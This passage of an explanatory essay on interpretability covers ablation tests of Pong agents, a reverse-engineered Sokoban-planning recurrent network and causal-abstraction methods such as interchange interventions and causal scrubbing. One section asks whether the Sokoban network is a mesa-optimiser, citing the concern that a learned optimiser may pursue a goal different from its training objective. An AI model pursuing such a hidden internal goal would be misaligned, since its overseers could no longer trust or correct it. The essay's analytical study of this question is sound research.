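In the three-neuron agent in the table's first row, neuron 54 barely distinguishes between actions. Its Fisher discriminant ratio is 0.014, against 0.724 for neuron 42 and 0.801 for neuron 47. This ratio compares how much a neuron's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. Without neuron 54, the agent falls from +19.4 to +7.4, which gives the neuron a necessity of 0.30.

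Norton calls neuron 54 a "value encoder", but the value head doesn't choose moves, so the neuron must have an effect on the policy that the Fisher ratio didn't detect.

The invented agent shows how this can happen. It goes up or down depending on the arrival height h minus the paddle's height p. Consider four states:

| Arrival height h | Paddle height p | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | up |
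| 90 | 100 | up |
| 60 | 50 | down |
| 110 | 100 | down |

The paddle's average height is 75 both when the agent goes up and when it goes down, so the paddle unit's Fisher ratio is 0. But setting the paddle unit to zero makes the agent go down in all four states, which is wrong in two. Setting the arrival unit to zero makes it go up in all four, which is also wrong in two, so the units are equally necessary. The Fisher ratio is computed for one unit at a time, so it can't detect a unit that matters only in comparison with another.

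The evidence for the value label is weak, because neuron 42 correlates with the value estimate about as strongly (0.513) as neuron 54 does (0.516). Norton also trained a small network to predict the value estimate from all three neurons, and it explained 99.3 per cent of the variance. This is expected, because the agent's own value head gets almost all its input through these three neurons.

Norton may well be right that the value estimate shaped neuron 54 during training, since both heads share the layer. Setting the neuron to its average activation instead of zero would help show what it does for the policy. If the agent still wins by 19 points, the policy needs only a constant input from the neuron. If the margin falls again, the policy depends on how the neuron's activation changes from frame to frame.

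### Removing a whole layer

Norton's main test of necessity removes all the active neurons at once. Every Pong agent tested then scores −21, which Norton takes as confirmation that the active neurons are a bottleneck carrying everything the agent needs. The test proves very little where all 64 neurons are active, as in the agents with trained image layers, because removing them all cuts the only route from the screen to the action. Any network built this way would then press the same button in every frame, which in Pong loses every point.

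The test isn't much more informative for the sparse agents. Their other neurons are already nearly silent, so removing the three active ones also cuts off almost everything that comes from the screen. The sufficiency test has the opposite weakness in the fully active agents, because they have no inactive neurons to set to zero. For one of them, Norton reports +19.7 before the test and +19.6 after, and the difference of 0.1 is just the variation between games.

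Norton also repeated the removal test at 47 points during the training of three sparse agents and got −21 every time, starting with the first check after 5 million steps. Norton concludes that the active neurons were necessary before the agents could play. But at that first check, two of the three agents already scored −21, the lowest possible margin, with nothing removed, so the necessity formula gives 0 divided by 0 for them. The number of active neurons did settle early, by 15 to 30 million steps, and the agents began to win 35 to 105 million steps after that.

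For an agent with 64 active neurons, a more useful test would be to remove a few at a time and compare the loss with that from removing random groups of the same size, as Shi and colleagues do for language models. Even this test has a weakness, because when they replaced the removed parts with values from other inputs, removing two of the published circuits did more damage than removing the entire network.

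### Neurons that do nothing in Freeway

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. A car that hits the chicken only pushes it back, so an agent that always holds the up button gets about 65 per cent of the best possible score without using the screen. Agents that learn to dodge the cars score about 33 points. The table shows four of Norton's agents with frozen image layers.

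| Active neurons | Score | Active neurons of first layer removed | Active neurons of second layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 21.3 |

The active neurons made almost no difference in the first and last agents. Norton calls such neurons vestigial. Another agent scored 21.1 with no active neurons, so its constants alone must have held the button up. A count of active neurons therefore doesn't show that the agent uses them, and Norton rightly treats ablation as the better test.

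Norton classes the agents that fell to 0 as having working bottlenecks, but the zeros have a simpler possible explanation. With a layer silenced, the agent presses one button for the whole game. It scores about 21 if that button is up and 0 otherwise. A score of 0 therefore shows that the agent needed these neurons to press up, but not that they carried any information about the cars. The agent with five neurons even did slightly better when its second layer was silenced, which cut off every signal from the traffic. Setting the neurons to their average values instead would show whether they do more than keep the agent pressing up.

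### From three neurons to an account

Nobody has shown what the three Pong neurons compute from the ball and the paddles. Anyone with the network can read each neuron's 3,136 weights, but those weights apply to random image features that mean nothing on their own. A complete account would need a formula that predicts each neuron's activation from the positions and velocities of the objects, and another that describes how the second layer turns the three activations into logits.

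For each action, the average activations of the three neurons can be treated as a point in space. Norton gives the distances between these points as 127.3 for up and down, 107.2 for up and stay, and 20.5 for stay and down. The two shorter distances add up to 127.7, so the point for stay lies almost on the line between the other two. We might expect this if the agent compares its paddle with some target height and stays when the error is small. But the intercept, ball-following and opponent-following accounts all involve such a comparison, so the distances don't favour any of them.

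The random image layers do pass on enough information for a simple rule to predict most of an expert player's actions. Norton fitted a weighted sum of the layers' outputs to those actions, and it predicted 90.9 per cent of them using 1,091 of the 3,136 outputs. Here too, the opponent's paddle could have supplied much of the information. We also can't rule out that this agent memorised a sequence of actions, because it trained in a game without sticky actions. Norton argues that Pong forces an agent to react, but two of three frozen Breakout agents trained without sticky actions lost more than 90 per cent of their score when Norton tested them with sticky actions.

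The work on GPT-2 small illustrates what knowing the neurons' jobs would add. Wang and colleagues had found that the model identifies John as the giver partly because his name appears twice. They predicted that it would get confused if Mary's name also appeared twice. When they tested such sentences, the share in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When they repeated John's name once more instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but they based their prediction on what the parts do, and a list of necessary parts would not have suggested it.

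A similar prediction for the Pong agent might be that neuron 47's activation falls when the opponent's paddle moves up and the ball stays where it is, and that the agent then moves its own paddle up too. The three scores and the twelve lost points don't support this prediction or its opposite.

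## A Sokoban-playing network explained down to its weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than listing a network's necessary parts. It traces how a Sokoban-playing agent chooses a move, from the picture to the action, and identifies the weights responsible for much of that process. To the researchers' knowledge, no other network of this complexity has been described in as much detail, but they still call the work a partial reverse-engineering in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

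### The puzzle and the network

The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level is a 10 by 10 grid with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, gains 10 for solving the level and loses 0.1 for every step. Each square is a single coloured pixel in the input, so the network needs little processing to identify what the square contains.

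*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the design. The network's core is a stack of three convolutional layers, each with 32 channels the same size as the board. Before every move, the network runs these layers three times in sequence, which makes nine layers of computation. It has a memory because it carries its activations over from one move to the next. After the last pass, a fully connected part computes the logits and the value estimate from the last layer's output. This part holds about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights.

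Each layer updates its channels at each pass as follows:

o = tanh(W_e ∗ e + W_1 ∗ h_below + W_2 ∗ h_old + b)

c = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

Here h is the layer's output (its hidden state), e is the encoded picture, h_below is the output of the layer below, h_old is the layer's own output from the previous pass, c is a second store of memory, and ∗ is a convolution. The first layer uses the third layer's previous output as h_below. The arrays o, i, j and f are the layer's gates. They have the same form but separate weights, and j and f use a function that keeps them between 0 and 1.

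A kernel is the 3 by 3 grid of weights that connects one channel to another. With three layers, four gates, two sources and 32 channels at each end, the network has 3 · 4 · 2 · 32 · 32 = 24,576 kernels. Interpreting them is impractical without some idea of what the channels represent.

### Signs of planning

Guez and colleagues trained the network with a model-free algorithm, so nothing in its design simulates the game to try out moves in advance. The agent still solved 99 per cent of new levels from the standard set. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven, compared with 18.5 per cent for a smaller network of the same type. The agent also solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which let the network keep computing on the same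 picture.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour of this kind. Such a definition can't distinguish a planner from a network with very good rules of thumb, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computation of an agent of the same design, which they had trained themselves, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

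For the first condition, they trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it, if ever, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square and did far better than a probe on the raw board. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

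For the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the direction that would start the agent or box along it. The table gives the share of levels the agent then solved by the long route, which it does not normally take.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
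|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions, scaled to the same length, often worked too. But their success varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the agent's route. The probe directions were much more reliable, so the predicted routes influence the agent's moves.

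The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is weaker and consists of levels where a predicted route ran into a problem and then changed. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the earlier study of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed in detail, reports a search that found no activation representing the value of each competing plan. It tentatively concludes that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

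### Channels that hold a route

Probes combine many channels, which makes it hard to tell which weights to inspect. Taufeeque and colleagues went through all 96 channels by hand and found that single channels represent the routes. They first had to correct for position and sign, because most channels are shifted by about a square relative to the board, and some use negative values where others use positive ones.

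| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will be pushed in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move off this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's very next move, at the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's very next move, on all squares |
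| Entity | 8 | A target, and sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels, and the other 37 are non-path channels. Having several channels for each direction helps the network plan for two boxes that must cross the same square at different times, one going right and the other going down. Short-term channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. While the first box still has to go right, the short-term "right" channel shuts a gate in the short-term "down" channel. The second box's move stays in the long-term "down" channel and passes into the short-term one when the first box has moved.

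### How a route grows

The network starts each route from the picture. Its encoder, which processes the picture first, is two convolutions with no non-linear step between them, so multiplying their weights by those leading into a gate gives a single 9 by 9 filter from pixels to the gate. For a channel that marks pushes to the right, this filter typically activates a few squares to the right of a box and a few squares to the left of a target, because a box whose last push is to the right reaches the target from the left.

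Kernels between path channels then lengthen these fragments. In idealised form, with x counting squares to the right and y counting squares down, the forward kernels do this to the "right" channel R and the "down" channel D:

new R(x, y) = w · R(x − 1, y) + v · D(x, y − 1)

A box pushed right from the square at x − 1 lands on x, and the first term continues the push from there. The second term makes a turn, because a box pushed down from the square above also lands here and may go right next. The backward kernels reverse the reasoning:

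new R(x, y) = w · R(x + 1, y) + v · D(x + 1, y)

If the route continues from the square to the right, pushing the box right from here would bring it onto the route. In the trained network, w is larger than v, so routes continue straight unless something stops them. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan-extension kernels. The weights encode where a box ends up after each push, so they amount to part of a model of the game's rules, which the network was never given explicitly in training.

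Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and the target is on square 6. The encoder activates the "right" channel at squares 1 and 5. One round of extension adds squares 2 and 4, and a second adds square 3, which completes the route. Each convolution with a 3 by 3 kernel can extend the route by only one square, so a long route takes several passes. This explains why extra time helps the agent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes the agent pacing in circles before it touches a box, mostly in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of the circling in those first five steps.

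The same kernels would also extend the route past the target and backward beyond the box if negative signals did not cancel their contribution where the route should end. These signals come from the encoder and from channels that mark fixed features such as targets.

### Dropping a bad route

A negative activation travels along a route just as a positive one does. If a route runs into a wall, the gates produce a negative value there, and the extension kernels carry it back square by square. The route's activation weakens, starting at the blocked end, and another route can replace it.

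Taufeeque and colleagues followed this in a 20 by 20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because the straight kernels are stronger than the turning ones. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative activation then spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the junction. The alternative turn became active and met the route growing from the box. When the researchers flipped the sign of the negative values near the second wall, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

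Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on 512 levels, using moments when an activation on a route had fallen by more than half right after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, including choosing between directions. That is plausible, but about half of the short-term cases still lack a tested explanation.

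### Choosing one direction

Two good routes can start from the same box. The kernels between short-term box channels decide between them: on the whole, each channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions at the same square. Say that at each pass a channel keeps 1.2 times its own activation and loses 0.8 times its rival's. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, the values are 0.32 and 0.12 after one pass, and 0.29 and −0.11 after two. The gap doubles each time, and "right" has dropped out. (The numbers are invented, and the real gates are not linear.)

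Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, down then right and right then down. The network soon settled on "down" first, because the weights through which "down" strengthens itself are slightly larger. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. They call this competition a winner-takes-all mechanism. It doesn't affect the long-term channels, so those channels can store plans for later moves.

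### From the route to the next move

The network must convert a box's route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one kernel copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box.

The grid next-action channels then pick out the part of the agent's route at the agent's square. If the agent is about to move down, the "down" channel is active there. The pooled next-action channels take the maximum over the board and spread it to every square, and the fully connected part computes the action from them. After the move, the new picture shows the agent or a box in a new place, and the encoder's filters cancel the step just taken.

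### What the ablations and edits establish

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the path channels hold the plan. They erased the information stored in chosen channels by setting their previous values to zero, then let the network recompute the channels from the current picture and the other channels. They measured the drop in the share of medium levels solved, relative to the intact network.

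- Resetting the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent.
- Resetting the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.
- Resetting 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

The third result matters most, because it compares groups of equal size. It also shows that the plan is spread over many channels, since removing 37 of the 59 does less damage than removing all 59. But we would expect the same numbers under any account in which these channels store the plan, whether the routes grow from both ends or from one, and whether or not the competition works as described.

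They also edited activations to change the agent's next action in 10,000 positions. They counted an edit as successful if it could make the agent take any one of the alternative actions.

| Edited quantity | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
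| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative. The fully connected part chooses the action from the pooled channels, so controlling those channels only controls the last step before the output. The box-movement channels are several steps further back, so their 86.3 per cent is better evidence that the plan drives the action. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers also included positions where it is.

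Taufeeque and colleagues argue that single channels beat probes because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Single channels score much higher for the agent's moves, but for the boxes they score 86.3 per cent against 82.5 for the probes, each with a margin of error of more than 2 points, so the two may be equally good. The probe scores are the best-case figures from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which count a success if any of the three other directions could be induced without getting the box stuck. Averaged over all edits, the same probes scored 49.3 and 7.1 per cent.

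### Predictions that depend on the mechanism

Stronger evidence comes from results that would have been hard to predict without reading the weights. The network, trained only on 10 by 10 levels, could solve long zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on every larger one. It failed because a route's activation in the channels fades as the route grows, and beyond 10 to 15 squares it is too weak to extend the route. For example, if each extension passed on 0.9 of the previous activation, 0.21 of the original would be left after 15 squares and 0.015 after 40.

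Based on this diagnosis, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the kernels that update and maintain the hidden states by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the blocked route, which it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only those of the path channels, did not work as well.

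The paper gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4 in its main text but 1.2 in its appendix. The appendix also shows the same level at 1.4, where the route gets stuck in a loop and the other activations become chaotic. The example above suggests why. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the fading factor from 0.9 to 1.08, which keeps a route from fading, but multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.26, so a wrong route also grows strongly and the negative signals may no longer be able to erase it.

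The fully connected part of the network accepts only 10 by 10 boards, so for these larger boards the researchers also replaced it with a probe of 135 weights. The probe picks the same action as the original 77.9 per cent of the time. The result therefore supports the account of how routes form, but provides little evidence about how the original output part uses them.

The mechanism also predicts that the network can make the mistake of choosing a longer route. The network picks the route that connects first and most strongly, and the path channels don't record length. Short routes usually win only because they take fewer passes to complete. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the starting activations, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one because its final stretch was straight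 and arrived with more activation. When the longer route was missing three squares instead, the network chose the shorter one. Someone who had only watched the agent play would probably have predicted the shorter route both times. However, the test used a single level and activations that normal play would not produce.

### What the account leaves out

Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label. The researchers say these are not very useful to the network, and resetting the non-path channels has only a small effect, which is consistent with this. Some labels are also imprecise. In their notes, the researchers mark one of the combined path channels as unclear, with a single square that seems to track either value or time.

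To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the future moves of the agent and boxes. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.48 for combined ones. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for a little under half of the variance. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because the simple prediction leaves out rejected routes and the gradual build-up of a plan. The unlabelled channels reached 0.40, not far below the combined ones, so they may also carry part of the plan.

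The weights are also less tidy than the idealised formulas. The clean forward and backward patterns appear in averages over many kernels. Many of the individual kernels between "box down" channels match the ideal pattern, but most do not, usually because they are shifted or have an extra square or two. The analysis also mostly ignores the memory c. Fixing c at its average at the start of each step lowered the solve rate by about 21 per cent, so the simplified network does not fully match the real one.

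Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second, and comes back to the first, which saves walking. The account doesn't cover how the network determines when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the network's route for reasons unrelated to the best solution.

Nearly all of the detailed work concerns one trained network. In four others of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, an automatic method found 28 to 36 channels that represent the agent's or boxes' moves, compared with 38 in the original. Averaged kernels showed the forward and backward patterns in all four networks and the competition between directions in most of them. The method is rough. On the original network, its choice of movement channels agreed with the hand labels at an F1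 score of 73.7 per cent. These results make it likely that this design regularly learns this kind of solution to Sokoban, but it is unknown whether other designs do.

The tests also examine the mechanism one part at a time. They show that a wall's negative signal removes a route and that competition removes a rival, but not that these parts together produce the network's choice on an ordinary level. To show that, the whole described algorithm has to match the network when the same changes are made to both. The next section covers this formal standard.

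### Is the network an internal optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues also present their network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The concern is that its goal may differ from the one it was trained on. Taufeeque's group had called the network a mesa-optimiser in *Pacing Outside the Box*, before tracing its mechanism.

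The claim rests on finding the usual parts of a search algorithm in the weights. The path channels represent possible routes, the extension kernels act as a model of what each push does, and the strength of a route's activation serves as its value when routes compete. This value differs from the training reward. The reward falls by 0.1 with each step, but the path channels don't represent a route's length, as the 13-square route showed.

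The first two ingredients are well supported, but the third is weaker because a route's activation does not estimate how well the route will turn out. The activation depends on how soon the two ends meet, how straight the route is, and a slight built-in advantage for "down" over "right". The authors acknowledge that it differs from an ordinary value function, and they call it "sort of a value function" in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The network optimises if that only requires building several candidate routes, discarding those that fail and keeping one that reaches the target. It does not if optimising requires comparing plans by their predicted results, which is how *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* defines search.

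On that looser reading, much simpler networks also qualify. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network, from the same line of research, that solves mazes by blocking off dead ends. The paper calls it technically a learned optimiser because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow to teach much about more capable optimisers. The Sokoban network solves a harder puzzle, but its range of goals is also narrow, since its path channels represent where boxes and the agent will go, and its routes start from the pixels that mark boxes, targets and the agent.

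## Testing an account by swapping internal quantities

Each experiment on the Sokoban network changed one thing, such as the negative signal from a wall, and checked one consequence. A stricter test requires the account to predict what the network does after a change to any quantity the account names. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) states this requirement formally, to rule out "just-so" stories that sound right but have nothing to do with the network's internal workings.

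### Matching changes, matching effects

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the low-level model L, the variables are the network's pixels, activations and logits, and the rules come from its weights. In the high-level model H, the variables and rules are the quantities and equations of the account. An alignment connects the two models in two ways:

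- It sorts the network's variables into groups that don't overlap. Every variable in the account gets a group with at least one member, and a leftover group takes whatever has no counterpart.
- For each variable in the account, it gives a translation from the activations in the group to a value of the variable.

For the invented Pong circuit, the alignment could look like this:

| Variable in the account | Part of the network | Translation |
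|---|---|---|
| State of the game | All the pixels | The positions and velocities they show |
| Arrival height h | Arrival unit | Activation 40 means height 40 |
| Paddle height p | Paddle unit | Activation 50 means height 50 |
| Three logits | Three logits | The same numbers |

The convolutional channels and the other units go into the leftover group. The account is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment if

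τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

for every intervention i that sets one or more whole groups to values the alignment can translate. L_i stands for all the values in the network after the intervention, and τ translates them into the account's variables. On the other side, ω translates the intervention itself, and H_ω(i) stands for the account's values after someone makes that change in the equations. It must not matter whether we change the network and then translate the result, or translate the change and then work out the equations.

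For example, we can set the arrival unit to 70 while the network processes the usual picture, with the paddle at 50. The logits become −2 for up, 2 for down and 0.5 for stay. Setting h to 70 in the equations gives an error of +20 and the same logits. The condition holds only if the network and the equations agree in this way for every picture and every setting.

Passing this test is harder than getting every action right. The original intercept equations include n, the number of steps until the ball arrives, so n needs its own group. The obvious candidates are the channels that detect the ball's direction. But a ball moving by (+4, −2) and a slower one moving by (+2, −1) activate the same channel when they are at the same place, although the first needs 10 steps to arrive and the second needs 20. No translation can turn one activation into two different values of n, so the original equations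 fail under this alignment, even though they predict every move. If we remove n and write h = y + v_y · (140 − x) / v_x, the account passes.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three simplifications: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. In their example, a small network with hand-set weights receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Four of its hidden units together represent a single true-or-false variable, whether the first pair matches. An account can therefore be much coarser than the network and still be an exact abstraction of it, if the details it omits do not affect the quantities it keeps.

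### One swap, worked through

Researchers can't try every setting of every group, and many of those settings would never occur in the network. They therefore use interchange interventions, which take their values from real inputs. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace a group's activations with those from another input, the source. They then make the same swap in the account's equations and compare the predicted output with the network's.

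In the base state, the ball is at (100, 60) with velocity (+4, −2), and the paddle is at 50. In the source state, the ball is at (100, 40) with velocity (+4, +3). The source ball needs 10 steps to reach the agent's side and falls 30 units on the way, so it arrives at 70.

| Agent | Base state | Swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | error −10, up (0.57) | arrival height from 40 to 70 | error +20, down (0.81) |
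| Ball-following | error +10, down (0.57) | ball's height from 60 to 40 | error −10, up (0.57) |

The source ball is higher on the screen than the base ball but will arrive lower, so the two swaps move the agents' paddles in opposite directions. If a researcher overwrites the unit that supposedly holds the arrival height and the paddle goes up, the intercept account is wrong about that unit.

The swap copies only the arrival height, so the position of the paddle in the source state shouldn't matter. We can use this to make the test harder. Suppose the source paddle is at 90. An intercept agent goes up when it sees the source picture, because 70 is above 90 on the screen, and it also goes up when it sees the base picture. After the swap it should go down, because the arrival height is now 70 and the base paddle is at 50. Neither picture alone produces this action, so the swap tests whether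 the network combines the two quantities as the account describes.

This source also reveals a subtler mistake, where the network's "arrival unit" actually holds the error, with the paddle's height already subtracted. Such a network plays exactly like the invented agent. If both paddles are at 50, the swap carries over an error of +20, and the network goes down as predicted. If the source paddle is at 90, the swap carries over −20, and the network goes up instead.

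### Counting over many pairs

Real networks rarely match an account perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (swaps after which network and account give the same output) / (all swaps tried)

If the base and the source are the same input in every pair, the swap changes nothing inside the network, and the score is the share of inputs on which the account correctly predicts the agent's action.

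The choice of pairs can make a false account look good. Suppose a network follows the ball, but a researcher mistakes the unit that holds the ball's current height for an arrival unit. The table shows swaps into the base state above from six sources, each with the ball at horizontal position 100 and moving 4 to the right per step.

| Source ball's height | Vertical velocity | Arrival height | Intercept account predicts | Network does |
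|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +3 | 70 | down | up |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | down | down |
| 90 | −1 | 80 | down | down |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | up | up |
| 20 | +1 | 30 | up | up |
| 70 | −4 | 30 | up | down |

The intercept account predicts the action correctly in four of the six cases, or 67 per cent. In those four, the ball's present height and its arrival height are on the same side of the paddle, so the action would have matched whichever of the two the unit held. If 95 of every 100 sources were like this, the false account would score 95 per cent. Researchers should therefore count only the pairs on which the rival accounts predict different actions. Here those are the first and last rows, and the intercept account is wrong on both.

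A pair is just as uninformative if the account predicts the same action before and after the swap, because a unit with no influence on the policy would also pass the test. For a true intercept agent in this base state, any source ball that arrives at 30 gives such a pair, since the agent was already going up.

Comparing only the most likely action also discards information. For the intercept agent, the swap from 40 to 70 should raise the difference between the down and up logits by 6 (0.2 times 30). If the arrival height had only half the weight in the agent's target, as in the mixed agent described earlier, the difference would rise by 3, but down would still be the most likely action. The general definition by Geiger and colleagues allows finer comparisons, because researchers choose a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over the interventions, and a way to summarise the results,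 such as an average. IIA is the special case that counts matching outputs.

An account can score perfectly and still be wrong if researchers compare only the outputs. Suppose we explain bouncing balls by claiming that the network first computes the straight-line height, 274 in the earlier example, and then corrects it to 78. The invented circuit stores 78 directly, without that step. If we label its arrival unit "straight-line height" and make the swaps, the actions always agree, because the account's corrected height always equals the height the network stores. The label is still wrong, because a ball flying straight to 78 produces the same activation as one that bounces there, though their straight-line heights are 78 and 274. To notice this, we would have to check the translation between activations and the account's quantities as well as the actions.

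A low score may mean that the account is false or that the researcher tested the wrong alignment. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a blog post on the early work, describes this as a clear limitation, because researchers had to work out for themselves which alignments to test and could miss structure that was there.

### Quantities spread over many units

The invented arrival unit holds only one quantity. A trained network is more likely to spread a quantity over many units that also carry other things, in which case swapping whole units doesn't work. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the activations to swap instead.

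Suppose a layer has two units, and their activations are

h · (0.8, 0.6) + p · (−0.6, 0.8)

where h is the arrival height and p the paddle's height. In the base state, h is 40 and p is 50, so the activations are (2, 64). In the source state with the paddle at 90, h is 70, and the activations are (2, 114). If we swap the first unit, nothing changes, and the agent still goes up. If we swap the second, both heights come over from the source, the error is 70 − 90 = −20, and the agent goes up again. The account predicts down, so a researcher who tried each unit in turn would wrongly reject it.

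To swap only the arrival height, we take the direction r = (0.8, 0.6) and calculate

a′ = a + (r · s − r · a) r

where a is the list of base activations and s is the list of source activations. Here r · s is 70 and r · a is 40, so we add 30 · (0.8, 0.6) to (2, 64) and get (26, 82). These activations represent an arrival height of 70 and a paddle height of 50, and the agent goes down.

In a real network, nobody knows r in advance, so the search starts from an arbitrary direction, or from several at right angles to each other. For each pair of inputs, the account implies an output that the network should give after the swap. Gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, then adjusts the directions to make the network give that output as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

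In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network trained on the matching-pairs task. The account was that the network first checks each pair and then compares the two results, and it reached an IIA of 100 per cent. An account of a language model also reached 100 per cent. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, and the account had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two differing words (a dog is a mammal, for instance).

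The two perfect scores turned out to have different explanations. In the matching-pairs network, the directions encoded only whether the pair matched, not the shapes themselves. In the language model, the apparent representation of the relation between two words was two separate representations, one for each word, and later layers still had to compute how the words were related.

The same could happen in Pong. Swapping both units in the two-unit layer above carries over the source's whole error. An account in which this layer already holds the error would therefore pass every such swap, although the network subtracts the paddle's height only later. We can tell the account is wrong because the arrival height can also be swapped alone, which would be impossible if the layer held only the difference.

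With the search, a researcher does not have to guess where a quantity is, but still has to supply the account. Because the search chooses the directions that make the account succeed, only a score on pairs not used for fitting is evidence. Even then, more than one account may pass, which the next section discusses.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Interchange interventions test the quantities that an account names. Causal scrubbing also tests its silence about everything else. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, developed the method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in 2022. An account implies that many activations are interchangeable, either because they stand for the same value or because they don't matter. The method makes all of these replacements at once and checks whether the network's behaviour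 survives:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. Look at the parts that feed into the output. For each one that has a counterpart in the account, pick another input at random on which that quantity has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the parts that have no counterpart, pick any input at random and use their activations from it.
4. Work backwards from each of the parts in step 2 in the same way, with a fresh choice of inputs at every stage, until you reach the network's input.
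5. Compute the output from this patchwork, and repeat with many reference inputs to get an average.

Suppose the reference input in Pong is the base state. Under the intercept account, we can replace the arrival unit's activation with its value from any frame in which the ball will arrive at 40, such as one with the ball at (60, 80) and velocity (+4, −2), where the ball arrives after 20 steps. We can take the paddle unit's activation from any frame with the paddle at 50, and the rest of the layer's activations from a random frame. If the account is right, the agent still goes up with probability 0.57.

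Now suppose we scrub the same network under the ball-following account. We can replace the arrival unit's value with its value from any frame in which the ball's current height is 60. If the ball in that frame is flying flat, the unit holds 60, the error becomes +10, and the agent most likely goes down. This changes the agent's behaviour, so the account is wrong.

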